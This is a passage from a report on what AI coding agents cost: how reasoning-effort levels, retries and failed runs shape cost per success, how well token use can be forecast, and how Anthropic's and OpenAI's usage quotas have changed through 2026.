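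The experiment therefore doesn't show what raising the effort costs. It does show that two averages can differ this much under the same documented setting, even over 150 calls each, so anyone who compares effort levels on a handful of tasks should expect gaps this large even when effort makes no difference. Moon reports one real comparison between low and high effort, on GPT-5.4-mini. High effort cost four times as much per call and both levels solved four problems, but the comparison used only five.

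Because the effort labels are this loose, the number of reasoning tokens the provider reports for each call is a better record of what the customer bought. Customers can also use this number to notice when a provider changes what "high" means.

### When extra effort is worth paying for

Let $p$ be the probability that a run succeeds, $C$ its expected cost and $V$ the value of a success compared with a failure. Moving from a lower to a higher effort level pays when

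$$(p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}}) \times V > C_{\text{high}} - C_{\text{low}}$$

The Astropy bug from Smékal's study makes a good example. With only the raw test log, raising the effort from low to max lifted the success rate from 47% to 99%, a gain of 52 percentage points. Smékal doesn't list the cost of this particular combination, but the average increase across all tasks was $0.444. Max effort then beats low effort if a fix is worth more than

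$$\frac{\$0.444}{0.52} \approx \$0.85$$

Almost any bug worth reporting passes that test. But when the same model had a structured specification of the same bug, it succeeded in 99.6% of runs across the three effort levels. Even on the generous assumption that max effort raised that rate by a full percentage point, the fix would have to be worth more than $44 to justify the extra effort, about fifty times as much as with the poorer description.

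The rule should be applied one effort level at a time. With the raw log, high effort solved the Astropy bug 99% of the time, the same as max, and presumably cost less. A customer who compared only low and max would miss this and conclude that max was worth buying. In the ARC-AGI-3 runs with the Standard harness, max scored higher and cost less than every other level, so the right-hand side of the inequality is negative and max is the better choice whatever a success is worth.

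$V$ has to include the damage a failure does. If a failed run leaves a bug that nobody notices until it reaches customers, $V$ may be far larger than the cost of having a developer write the fix. If an automatic test catches the failure at once, rerunning the agent may be cheaper than paying for more effort the first time.

Higher reasoning effort also makes tasks take longer, and the delay can cost more than the extra tokens. In Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-6 Astra took 16 minutes longer per task at max effort than at low, and the tokens cost $4.82 more. The delay costs $16 if a developer who costs $60 an hour sits and waits, over three times as much as the extra tokens, but nothing if the agent runs overnight.

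The two success probabilities are hard to estimate when they are close. Fifteen runs at each level are enough to tell 47% from 99%, but reliably telling 98% from 99% takes more than 2,000 runs at each level, which would cost about $1,600 at Smékal's average prices. Few customers could justify paying that much to find out whether a higher setting helps with a task that low effort already completes almost every time.

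## The cost of a finished task, and how far it can be predicted

Providers list prices per token, such as $50 per million output tokens. Benchmark reports usually give the cost per task, which is the average bill for one attempt, successful or not. Someone who needs a bug fixed also pays for the failed attempts, so their real cost is the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. A model that is cheap by one measure can be expensive by another.

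### From cost per task to cost per success

Suppose every attempt costs $c$ on average and succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on earlier attempts, and the customer reruns the agent until it succeeds. The first attempt always takes place, a second takes place with probability $1-p$, a third with probability $(1-p)^2$, and so on. The expected cost is

$$c + (1-p)\,c + (1-p)^2\,c + \dots = \frac{c}{p}$$

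An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $4 per success. An agent that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $3.33, so it is cheaper per success even though each attempt costs more.

Providers can use the same ratio. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for distributed AI inference, divides the full cost of serving a model, including hardware, energy and failures, by the number of requests that finish correctly and on time.

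Moon also calculated the cost per correct answer on the 30 maths problems from the previous section, including the cost of wrong answers. Sonnet 5 attempted each problem five times and the other two models attempted each once, all at default effort.

| Model | Correct answers | Cost per call | Cost per correct answer |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.077 |
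| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.216 |

Fable 5 cost almost nine times as much per correct answer as Terra. Terra worked through all 30 problems for about $0.70 and Fable 5 for $6.47, but Fable 5 got only two more right, at an additional cost of $2.89 each. Another try with Terra at each of those two problems would cost a few cents, but it could help only if Terra missed them through bad luck and not because it can't solve them. One call per problem isn't enough to tell which.

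### When retrying doesn't help

The formula $c/p$ assumes that every task has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that an agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. Its overall success rate is 50%, so $c/p$ gives $4. But retrying until every task is done costs $2.22 per easy task and $20 per hard one, an average of $11.11.

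Retrying a task that an agent never solves only adds to the cost. Of the 500 software issues that Bai and colleagues gave to eight models, every model solved 230 and no model solved 100. If an agent always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20, at $2 per attempt, one attempt at each task costs $200, or $2.50 per success. Three more attempts at each of the 20 failures add $120 and no successes, which raises the cost per success to $4.

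Retrying also depends on noticing failures. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time and an automatic test catches 80% of its bad fixes. The test then passes 60% of attempts, and the customer pays $3.33 per accepted fix instead of the $4 they would pay if the test caught every bad fix. The agent seems cheaper, but one in six accepted fixes is wrong, so each correct fix still costs $4, plus the cost of any damage the wrong fixes do.

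If a person has to check each attempt at a cost of $h$, the cost per success becomes $(c+h)/p$. This can change which agent is cheaper. By token cost alone, an agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time costs $4 per success, while one that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $5. If each check costs $10, the first agent costs $24 per success and the second costs $17.50.

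*ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) proposes a cost model that includes human review and correction as well as the tokens used on rejected work. El-Ramly gives no values for the model's constants and hasn't yet tested it on real projects, so it is useful as a checklist but can't produce an estimate.

### Why a lower price can mean a higher bill

The cost per task is roughly the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If one model's tokens cost a fifth as much as another's but it uses ten times as many, it costs twice as much per task.

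*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model with the lower listed price (input and output prices added together) had the higher total cost on the same set of questions. The first version, from March 2026, compared each pair of eight models on nine sets of questions. The model with the lower listed price cost more in 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 22%.

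In a May revision, Chen and colleagues extended the study to twelve sets of tasks, including agent work, and found reversals in 32% of the 336 total comparisons. If list prices were unrelated to the final bill, half the comparisons would be reversed, so the list price is still a guide to the bill, but a weak one.

In one example from the first version, GPT-5.2 solved a maths problem about a lottery with 461 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749 to reach the same answer. Their visible answers were about equally long. Gemini's answer cost 3.7 cents and GPT-5.2's cost 1.4 cents, even though Google charged $3 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $14.

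To test whether reasoning explains the reversals in general, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill with reasoning tokens priced at zero. The average number of reversals per set of questions fell from 6.1 to 1.8. In the revised study, they also attribute reversals to the number of turns, because one model may take ten times as many turns as another on the same task.

In the largest reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of questions, despite a lower listed price. That gap is less impressive than it sounds because Haiku ran with its extended thinking switched off. Gemini cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which did reason. As Moon points out, the study looks at cost separately from quality. A model that costs more per task may still cost less per success if it is right more often.

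### A price rise that barely raised the bill

GPT-6 Astra is an opposite case, a model with expensive tokens but a moderate cost per task. When OpenAI released it, its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested both models at max effort on its index of coding agents. Astra cost $7.09 per task, only about 15% more than Sol, and scored 62 to Sol's 55.

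Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol at 2.5 times the price per token, so it should have cost about 17% less. It actually cost 15% more, probably because most of the tokens it saved were cached input, which is cheap. If we treat the index score as a rough success rate, each success cost about $11.40 with Astra and $11.20 with Sol.

Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 62 on the coding index, but Astra cost about 40% less per task. The cost gap was wider on the company's general index, where both models scored 53 and Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task on that index, and Fable wrote 78,000. These September costs aren't comparable with the November ones in the previous section.

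The coding comparison covers harnesses as well as models, since Astra ran in Codex and Fable in Claude Code. Using fewer turns may lead to worse results. On a set of office tasks, Astra averaged 24 turns, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable, and its rating was lower than Sol's.

### What failed tasks cost

Bai and colleagues found similar differences in efficiency when models used the same harness on the same coding tasks. On average, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per issue than GPT-5. Using more tokens didn't reliably lead to better results, since Kimi K2 used the most tokens and solved the fewest issues.

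The models' ranking by token use changed little on the 230 issues that all of them solved, so working longer on hard issues that others abandon doesn't fully explain why some models use more tokens. The less efficient models opened and edited files more often, and about half of those actions repeated an earlier one on the same file.

Every model also tended to use more tokens on the 100 issues that none of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per issue for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models can't reliably tell when a task is hopeless. The unsolved issues may also involve more code to read, which would increase token use even for an agent that gave up at a sensible point.

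The cost of failures matters more as the success rate falls. If a successful run costs $c_s$ on average and a failed one $c_f$, then

$$\text{cost per success} = c_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_f$$

If 70% of runs succeed, and a successful run costs $2 and a failed one $4, each success costs an average of $3.71, including the cost of failed runs. If the agent stopped failing runs at $2, each success would cost $2.86. At a success rate of 30%, the same change would save $4.67 per success instead of $0.86.

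### Does spending more make a run less accurate?

Bai and colleagues also ranked each model's four runs on an issue from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy declined among the runs with the most tokens. They conclude that accuracy often peaks at intermediate cost, and that using more tokens may not improve results.

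The comparison is better than most because all four runs use the same model and issue, so the issue's difficulty can't explain the pattern. But nobody assigned the cost of each run in advance. An agent that takes a wrong turn early spends many more turns trying to recover, and is also more likely to fail. In that case the mistake causes both the cost and the failure, and stopping the run sooner would save money without making it succeed. The most expensive runs do contain far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, which fits this explanation. But the repetition could also happen because a long context confuses the model, in which case the extra spending would itself make failure more likely.

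An experiment would have to change only the budget. Smékal came close to this by accident. The coding runs described in the previous section originally had a limit of 60 turns, and 112 runs hit it. Smékal reran these with a limit of 120 turns, and 108 succeeded. The reruns started from scratch, so some may have succeeded through better luck rather than because of the higher limit. Still, so many successes make it unlikely that long runs are usually hopeless. But the model could solve these tasks almost every time, so a higher limit might help much less on harder ones.

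### How much the same task varies

Predicting a bill requires knowing how much it varies between runs of the same task under the same conditions. Bai and colleagues mention that token use can differ by up to 30 times between two attempts at one issue, but in their data the most expensive of four runs used, on average, only about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Smékal reports a typical spread in cost of 1.34 times.

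The last two figures agree when put on the same scale. Smékal's figure is a geometric standard deviation. If the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, about two thirds of runs on a task that typically costs $1 will cost between 75 cents and $1.34. Among four such runs, the most expensive typically costs about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to Bai and colleagues' average of two. Among fifteen runs, the ratio would be about 2.8, so ratios of the most expensive run to the cheapest can be compared only when the number of runs is the same.

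The ratio of 30 is an extreme. Eight models and 500 issues make 4,000 sets of four runs. If all of them varied as much as Smékal's did, the widest ratio would be around five or six, so some sets must vary far more than Smékal's. Bai and colleagues report that runs on expensive issues differ the most. If one run stopped almost immediately and another kept repeating the same steps, the ratio could reach 30, but they don't describe the runs that produced it.

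Some of this variation arises before an agent uses any tools. Chen and colleagues gave each of 60 maths problems to three models six times. The longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest on average, and 9.7 times as many in the most extreme case. The standard deviation averaged 29% of the mean, and they conclude that even the best possible forecast would be off by at least 29% on average. That figure is slightly too high, because the average error is smaller than the standard deviation. It would be about 23% if the token counts followed a bell curve.

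### Forecasts before the run starts

Expert time estimates and question length are weak predictors of cost. The experts who prepared the SWE-bench issues estimated how long a developer would need for each, and their estimates correlate only modestly with token use (a rank correlation of 0.32). About 7% of the issues they rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour. In Chen and colleagues' tests on single questions, the length of the question was almost useless as a predictor. Looking up the cost of similar past questions worked better, with 23% less error than always guessing the model's average.

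Bai and colleagues asked the agents to predict their own token usage. Each agent could inspect the code and run existing tests, but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The best correlation between estimated and actual usage was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those estimates accounted for about 15% of the variation. All the models also tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor would correct a constant bias, but it would not improve the correlation.

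Estimating the cost of a task also costs money. The estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task itself with GPT-5.2 and about a third as much with Sonnet 4.5. With two older Claude models, it cost more than twice as much as the task.

Smékal predicted a task's cost from measurements instead of asking for an estimate. The method treats the logarithm of the cost as the sum of two parts, one for the task itself and one for how it is run, meaning the wording of the description and the reasoning effort. Smékal estimated the second part from four tasks, then estimated the first part for the fifth task from a single run, called a probe. The probe used a full description at low effort and cost eleven cents on average.

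Without a probe, the forecasts for the fifth task had a median error of 161%, which is unsurprising because the five tasks' median costs ranged from $0.11 to $1.16. One probe reduced the error to 36%, and ten probes, which cost $1.13 in total, reduced it to 25%. One probe also raised the correlation between the forecasts and the cost of individual runs at a given effort level from 0.08 to 0.72.

Smékal presents 0.72 as an improvement on Bai and colleagues' 0.39, but the probe is itself an attempt at the task, an advantage the agents' own estimates lacked. Since the model nearly always solved these tasks, the probe had probably already fixed the bug, leaving no further cost to predict. The method is more useful for a recurring job, such as a nightly check of the same code, or for deciding whether a higher effort setting is affordable after a cheap attempt has failed. Five tasks and one model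 are also a small basis for a general claim.

### Forecasts that update during a run

Once a run is under way, part of the bill is known, and the turns so far contain clues about the rest. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built a forecasting system that uses both. It divides a session into segments and describes each by three numbers: the number of turns $n$, the growth in the context $g$, and the tokens $b$ used beyond what the turns would have read if the context had stayed at its starting length. If segment B follows segment A, the value of $b$ for the two together is

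$$b_{AB} = b_A + b_B + n_B\,g_A$$

The last term is the number of tokens used in B to reread what A added to the context. In the hundred-turn example from earlier in this report, the first ten turns use 295,000 tokens and add 20,000 to the context. The next ten do the same amount of new work but use 495,000 tokens. The difference is exactly $n_B\,g_A$, or 10 times 20,000.

TokenCast predicts these numbers with decision trees trained on finished runs. The trees use information such as the length of the last input, the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list, and how many turns have passed without progress. A second set of trees predicts the remaining tokens directly, and a final step combines the two forecasts. After every turn, the system adds the new forecast to the tokens already used. Because it makes no extra calls to a language model, all the forecasts for a coding run together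 take about 33 milliseconds.

Ouyang and colleagues trained and tested it on 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models. The table shows the average errors for GPT-5.4 on coding issues, in tokens and as a percentage of the average number of tokens remaining.

| Forecast | Error before the start | Error during the run |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Median of past runs | 179,000 (38%) | 130,000 (45%) |
| GPT-5.4's own estimate | 152,000 (32%) | 126,000 (44%) |
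| TokenCast | 144,000 (30%) | 80,000 (28%) |

Before a run starts, TokenCast is only a fifth better than always guessing the median of past runs, which requires no knowledge of the task. Across all the models and benchmarks, its error at this point was on average 2.2% higher than that of the best rival method. That comparison is slightly unfair to TokenCast, because the best rival varies from case to case. During a run, TokenCast's error was on average 27.8% lower than the best rival's.

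TokenCast's percentage error on the remaining tokens falls only slightly, from 30% before the run to 28% during it. Its forecast of the total improves mainly because fewer tokens are left to predict. An error of 80,000 tokens is about 17% of the 476,000 that an average run used.

TokenCast also predicts a range that should contain the actual usage 90% of the time. Ranges predicted before the run started contained it 82% of the time, and those predicted during the run 91%. The models' own ranges, predicted before the start, contained it only 53% of the time.

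The system needs training examples from the setting where it will be used. On a new type of task, its error during a run was 47% higher than that of the models' own estimates, but 15% lower after training on 20 tasks of that type. It also predicts tokens rather than dollars. For GPT-5.4, 99% of the tokens in these coding runs were input, most of it probably cached. If the cache expired, a run could use the predicted number of tokens and still cost much more than expected.

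### Fixed quotes and budget caps

Suppose a company offers to attempt a task for a fixed price based on one of Smékal's probes. Smékal calculates that the forecast has to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the task's average cost at a given setting in 90% of cases. The cost of a single run also varies around that average. If both the forecast error and this variation follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the company would have to quote about 2.1 times the forecast to avoid a loss on nine runs out of ten.

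A company with many customers can quote a lower price per task, because cheap runs offset expensive ones. Under the same assumptions, the average bill is about 18% above the forecast, since very expensive runs pull it up. For a batch of 100 similar tasks, quoting 1.3 times the forecast would cover the total nine times out of ten. But pooling doesn't remove bias, so if the forecasts are a third too low, the forecast total for the batch is too. Customers who know more about their tasks than the company does may also use the fixed price for the difficult ones and pay by the token for the rest.

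Promising to charge only for successes is even riskier, because the company has to predict $p$ as well as $c$. If a task never succeeds, the company can only stop trying and absorb the loss.

A budget cap puts the risk on the customer instead. It limits the bill, but the customer still pays for a run that hits the cap and gets nothing from it. With Smékal's spread of 1.34, a cap at twice a task's typical cost would stop only about one run in a hundred. If the typical cost is estimated from a single probe, the estimate may be wrong, and the same cap would stop about one run in nine, mostly ordinary runs of tasks whose cost was underestimated.

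A better rule ignores the money already spent. Let $r$ be the expected cost of finishing the run, $q$ the probability that it will then succeed, and $c/p$ the cost per success of starting again. Continuing is worthwhile if

$$\frac{r}{q} < \frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose a fresh start costs $4 per success. A run that has already cost $6 should continue if spending another $1 gives it a 50% chance of success, because that is $2 per success. A run that has cost only $1 should stop if finishing it would cost another $3 for a 40% chance, because that is $7.50 per success. A fixed cap of $5 would wrongly stop the first run and let the second continue.

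TokenCast can estimate $r$, at least in tokens, but it doesn't predict $q$. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded coding runs under seven different budgets and found that stopping rules based on its forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than fixed caps and let the same number of runs finish. But the test counts a run as finished even if its fix was wrong, and GPT-5.4 solved only about 40% of the issues. The saving in cost per success could therefore be larger or smaller than 21.3%, depending on whether the runs the rules stopped early would have succeeded.

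## Usage quotas and what they prevent

A subscriber to ChatGPT or Claude can run a hundred-turn coding session without increasing the monthly bill, but the session uses part of the plan's quota. When the quota runs out, the subscriber can't run more turns on the plan until the quota resets, even if those turns would be valuable.

### How a quota differs from other limits

A price makes every turn cost something, but it never stops a customer who can afford the next one.

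A rate limit, such as OpenAI's cap on tokens per minute, only slows customers down. In May 2026 Anthropic raised the input limit on the lowest tier of its metered service to 16 times the old level, according to 9to5Google's *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users*. Providers also call their quotas "rate limits", which makes the two easy to confuse.

Customers set budget caps themselves to avoid a large bill, and they can raise them at any time, whereas only the provider can raise a quota. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, suggested in a reply to the forum thread *I don't really get ULTRA Plan* taking the $20 plan and capping metered usage at $80. This works like a $100 plan but costs less in a quiet month. Employers can cap their staff's spending similarly.

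Agents also stop when the provider runs short of computing capacity, which can happen even when a subscriber has used little of their quota. Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages* treats this as a separate problem from quotas, one that typically eases as demand shifts over the day.

### How the five-hour and weekly limits interact

Most Claude plans have a five-hour limit, which restricts short bursts, and a weekly limit, which restricts total use over the week. The same usage counts toward both. According to Anthropic, the five-hour period starts with the subscriber's first message, and the allowance resets five hours later. The weekly allowance resets at a fixed time assigned to the account.

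Claude's five-hour usage limit resets all at once, although people often call it a rolling window. In a true rolling window, usage from 9:00 would stop counting at 14:00 and usage from 10:00 would stop counting at 15:00.

Suppose an agent uses up a five-hour allowance in two hours of steady work, and the weekly allowance equals eight five-hour allowances. Anthropic publishes neither number. In this example, the weekly allowance resets on Monday at 8:00 and work starts at 9:00.

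| How the agent runs | When the weekly allowance runs out | Hours of agent work |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| Two bursts each working day, from 9:00 and 14:00 | Thursday, 16:00 | 16 |
| Day and night, restarting at every reset | Tuesday, 22:00 | 16 |
| Day and night, with no five-hour limit | Tuesday, 1:00 | 16 |

The five-hour limit only delays work, but the weekly limit caps the total, so waiting for a five-hour reset doesn't help once the weekly allowance runs out. ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained* (2026) cites a warning from Anthropic that a burst of heavy use can exhaust the weekly allowance before the five-hour period ends. In the example, that could happen only if less than one full five-hour allowance were left for the week.

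The first message starts the five-hour usage period, so its timing matters. A developer who starts at 9:00 and runs out at 11:00 has to wait until 14:00. If a one-line message had started the period at 6:30, the allowance would return at 11:30. The developer would get no more usage over the week, but would wait half an hour instead of three hours.

Some plans also limit weekly use of one model family. On Claude's two most expensive individual plans, subscribers can use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable. A subscriber who reaches that limit can continue with another model, although the new model starts with an empty cache. Switching doesn't help with the five-hour limit or the general weekly limit, because use of any model counts toward both.

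### When an unattended run reaches a limit

If the subscriber hasn't turned on paid extra usage, Claude Code blocks further requests until the reset. Recent versions can hold an interactive session open and resume the task shortly after the reset, according to ccclub. With the allowance from the example, a run that starts at 22:00 stops at midnight, resumes at 3:00 and stops again at 5:00. By 8:00 the agent has done four hours of work in ten. If it reaches the weekly limit, the wait can last days.

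Codex, by contrast, lets a turn already in progress finish, subject to fair use, and makes only new turns wait, according to Morph, a company that sells a context-compaction model for coding agents. OpenAI's developers use "turn" to mean everything between a user's message and the final reply. If that meaning applies here, a long run that starts just before the limit could finish.

A pause also makes the rest of the session more expensive, because the cache expires. If the hundred-turn example on GPT-6 Astra stopped after turn 60 and resumed hours later, storing the history again would add about $1.59 at metered prices, as much as eight ordinary turns cost at that point. For a subscriber, this extra usage counts against the new allowance.

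If the subscriber has turned on paid extra usage, the run continues at Anthropic's metered prices until it reaches the monthly spend limit or uses up a prepaid balance. Late turns are the most expensive, so the turns after the switch can make up a larger share of the session's cost than of its length. In the same example, the last 40 turns account for $9.08 of the $16.91. Anthropic also reserves its one-hour cache for usage within the allowance, so after the switch the cache is more likely to expire while a slow test suite runs.

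OpenAI automatically uses purchased credits once the allowance runs out. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* warns that telling the agent to "ask me before using credits" doesn't add an approval step. Running several tasks at once can push the balance below zero, and the next purchase pays off the deficit first. Subscribers can set a monthly limit on automatic credit purchases, but the limit doesn't apply to credits they buy manually.

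### Why flat fees need quotas

Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $200 a month. Ninety-five of them cost the provider $100 each to serve, and the other five run agents around the clock and cost $5,000 each. The provider takes in $20,000 and spends $34,500, 72% of it on the five heavy users.

If the provider caps each subscriber at $1,000 of service, its spending falls to $14,500 and it keeps $5,500. The cap doesn't affect the 95 light users, and the heavy users still get service worth five times what they pay. In this example, the provider avoids a loss with any cap up to $2,100.

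The provider could raise the fee instead. Without a cap, it would have to charge everyone $345, more than three times what most subscribers use. If 47 of the light users left, the break-even fee for the remaining 53 subscribers would rise to about $562, which would drive away more light users. Economists call this adverse selection, and a quota avoids it by limiting how much the most expensive subscribers can use.

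Agents make the problem worse because they remove the natural limit on how much one person can use. Ten agents running day and night use a model for 1,680 hours a week, 42 times as much as someone who works with it for 40 hours. An uncapped plan is also worth reselling, since a $200 account that supplies $5,000 of service can serve many people who each pay a small share.

A cap on total usage doesn't control when people use the service. Providers need enough computers for the busiest hour, and capacity left idle at night can't be saved for the afternoon. That is the main argument for limiting usage over a short window. According to Morph, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, defended the five-hour limit in August 2026 by arguing that spreading the load allows a more generous weekly allowance. He also said that some casual users had "accidentally" used up a whole week's allowance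 in one session, so the short limit also protects subscribers whose agents use more than they intended.

### How Anthropic's limits have changed

In July 2025 Anthropic described its limits mainly in messages. Pro subscribers could expect around 45 messages every five hours if their conversations were short, according to its *About Claude Pro usage*. That unit suits a chat much better than an agent, which may make a hundred calls in response to one message.

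On 28 July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits, starting in late August. In the statement, quoted in Willison (2025), it estimated that they would affect less than 5% of subscribers. It said that some people ran Claude Code continuously, and that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan." Anthropic didn't specify whether that was the list price of the tokens or the cost of serving them, which may be far lower. Even if the limits affected less than 5% of subscribers, they could have been significant for people who run agents, since 5% of subscribers use most of the service in the example above.

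Anthropic loosened its limits in 2026 as it obtained more computing capacity. In May, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the five-hour limits for Claude Code would double and that Pro and Max subscribers would no longer get a smaller allowance at peak hours. From June to early August, Anthropic also doubled the five-hour limit in Cowork, its agent for office tasks, but left the weekly limit unchanged.

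Anthropic raised the weekly limit for Claude Code by 50% on 13 May as a temporary promotion. It extended the promotion four times over the summer, according to Notebookcheck. On 14 September, it replaced the promotion with a permanent increase of 25% (Saini, 2026, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*). The new limit was a quarter higher than the standard limit in early May, but a sixth lower than the one subscribers had all summer.

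The two permanent changes doubled the five-hour allowance but raised the weekly one by only 25%, so a week contained 37.5% fewer full five-hour allowances than before. A developer who used up every five-hour allowance would get more work done in each window but reach the weekly limit sooner.

Anthropic also planned to separate automated use from ordinary use. From 15 June 2026, agents run through scripts or other companies' tools would no longer have counted toward a subscription's limits. Zed, whose code editor can run Claude Code, told its users that they would instead get a monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on their plan, and then pay metered prices. This would have replaced a heavy user's large quota with a small prepaid balance.

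Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that scripts signed in with a subscription still draw on the subscription's limits. In October the company added monthly credits for its metered service to the more expensive plans, worth $100 on Max and $200 on the top plan. The amounts match those in the paused proposal, but the credits are in addition to the subscription's allowance. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, $200 would pay for about 45 of the hundred-turn sessions.

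The latest change removed the five-hour limit from the $200 plan. Anthropic announced it on 30 October 2026, although some reports date it to 1 November. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that the plan, previously called Max 20x, was renamed Ultra and kept the same price and weekly allowance. Newer accounts keep a temporary five-hour limit until Anthropic verifies them, a step it says is meant to prevent fraud and abuse.

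The name "Max 20x" had become misleading. In 2025, Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* described the plan as offering "20x more usage than Pro", which a later version changed to "20x more usage per session". 梦瑶 (2026) points out in *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”* that the weekly allowance was only ten times Pro's. If both used every five-hour window fully, a Max 20x subscriber would therefore have run out of weekly allowance after half as many windows as a Pro subscriber. Removing the five-hour limit lets an agent run through the night but doesn't increase the amount of work it can do in a week.

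### Allowances, credits and metered overage

The table compares the main individual plans. The Claude multiples come from Anthropic's current plan list, and the Codex terms are those Morph recorded in October 2026.

| Plan | Monthly price | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit |
| --- | ---: | --- | --- |
| Claude Pro | $20 | 1× | 1× |
| Claude Max | $100 | 5× | 5× |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | None for verified accounts | 10× |
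| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | 5–45 messages on GPT-6 Astra | Not published |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | None | Not published |

Each unit of weekly allowance costs $20 on all three Claude plans, so the more expensive plans offer no bulk discount. They do include monthly credits and let subscribers use Fable within the allowance, while Pro subscribers can use it only at metered prices.

OpenAI's terms have changed as often as Anthropic's. OpenAI suspended the five-hour limit in July 2026 and restored it for Plus in August. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to the $200 plan, then reopened it with a smaller allowance at the same price. Existing subscribers kept the old allowance until 29 October. Around then, OpenAI doubled the allowances on all three Pro plans, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026). Since OpenAI doesn't publish the weekly amounts,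 outsiders can't tell whether long-standing subscribers now have a larger allowance than they did in September.

Both companies also grant occasional resets, which a subscriber can save and use to refill an allowance early.

Credits are easier to compare with a metered bill. For Codex usage on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges 250 credits per million input tokens, 25 per million cached input tokens and 1,250 per million output tokens. Morph calculates that one credit equals four cents at API prices, with no surcharge for cache writes. At those rates, the hundred-turn session uses about 409 credits, or $16.36, slightly less than its metered price.

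That one session is worth four fifths of the monthly Plus fee. Morph estimates that a multi-file refactor on Astra costs $4.50 at API prices, so five in one window would exceed the fee. Subscribers who use much of their allowance are therefore probably paying far less than the metered price for their tokens.

Unused credits usually last 12 months from purchase, while an unused weekly allowance disappears at the reset. The provider can afford to offer a large allowance partly because most subscribers don't use all of it and can't save the rest for one very large project.

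Cursor has defined its allowance in dollars. According to an answer in its forum thread *Question about Sonnet 4 costs and the Ultra plan*, the $20 plan included $20 of model usage and the $200 plan included $400, each with an unspecified bonus. Without the bonus, the $20 plan is metered billing with a minimum spend, and the $200 plan is an advance purchase of usage at half price. These terms date from the time of Claude Sonnet 4, and Cursor may have changed them since.

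GitHub scheduled a similar change for 1 June 2026, when its individual Copilot plans would switch from counting "premium requests" to using AI Credits, according to AI Coding Pricing, an independent guide that cites GitHub's documentation. A count of requests, like OpenAI's old charge per message, doesn't reflect how much work each one involves.

### How limits change the way people work

Interrupted work is the most common complaint. 智东西 reports that developers on Claude's most expensive plan often hit the five-hour limit in the middle of writing or debugging code. Inventive HQ quotes a Codex message telling the user to try again in 4 days, 2 hours and 46 minutes. In *Claude’s (Weekly) Limits*, the blogger thinkingaides describes waiting until midnight for a reset, then learning that the weekly allowance was also used up and would not reset until Thursday at 10:00.

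Usage quotas can prevent heavy users from running agents for a full working day. In the post *Dramatic quota reduction after update*, a subscriber to Google's Ultra plan reported running several agents in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, for more than five hours while using no more than 20% of the quota. After an update, the quota ran out in under 90 minutes. If the work was comparable, the agents used the quota at least 16 times as fast. The post doesn't show whether Google had reduced the quota, changed how it counted usage, or both.

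Some users respond to quotas by switching providers or models. One Antigravity user concluded in *Ultra Plan = Free Plan* that $200 was better spent on Anthropic's metered service. In *This is the moment to push hard on Claude*, a Claude subscriber describes checking usage daily and moving some work to other models. Subscribers can also stay with one provider and choose a model that uses less of their quota. GPT-6 Luna uses a twentieth as many credits per token as GPT-6 Sol, so Plus allows hundreds or thousands of Luna messages per window.

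Others reschedule their work. They can start a demanding job just after a reset, save a banked reset for a heavy week, or let the harness wait and resume overnight. Rescheduling causes little inconvenience if nobody needs the result immediately, but it doesn't help a developer who has to supervise the agent during office hours.

This evidence shows what happens to people who hit the limits, but not how often people hit them, because satisfied subscribers rarely post about their quotas. Anthropic's estimate of under 5% is a forecast from 2025, when far less work ran through agents. Neither company has published how many runs its limits interrupt.

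### Opaque units and changing terms

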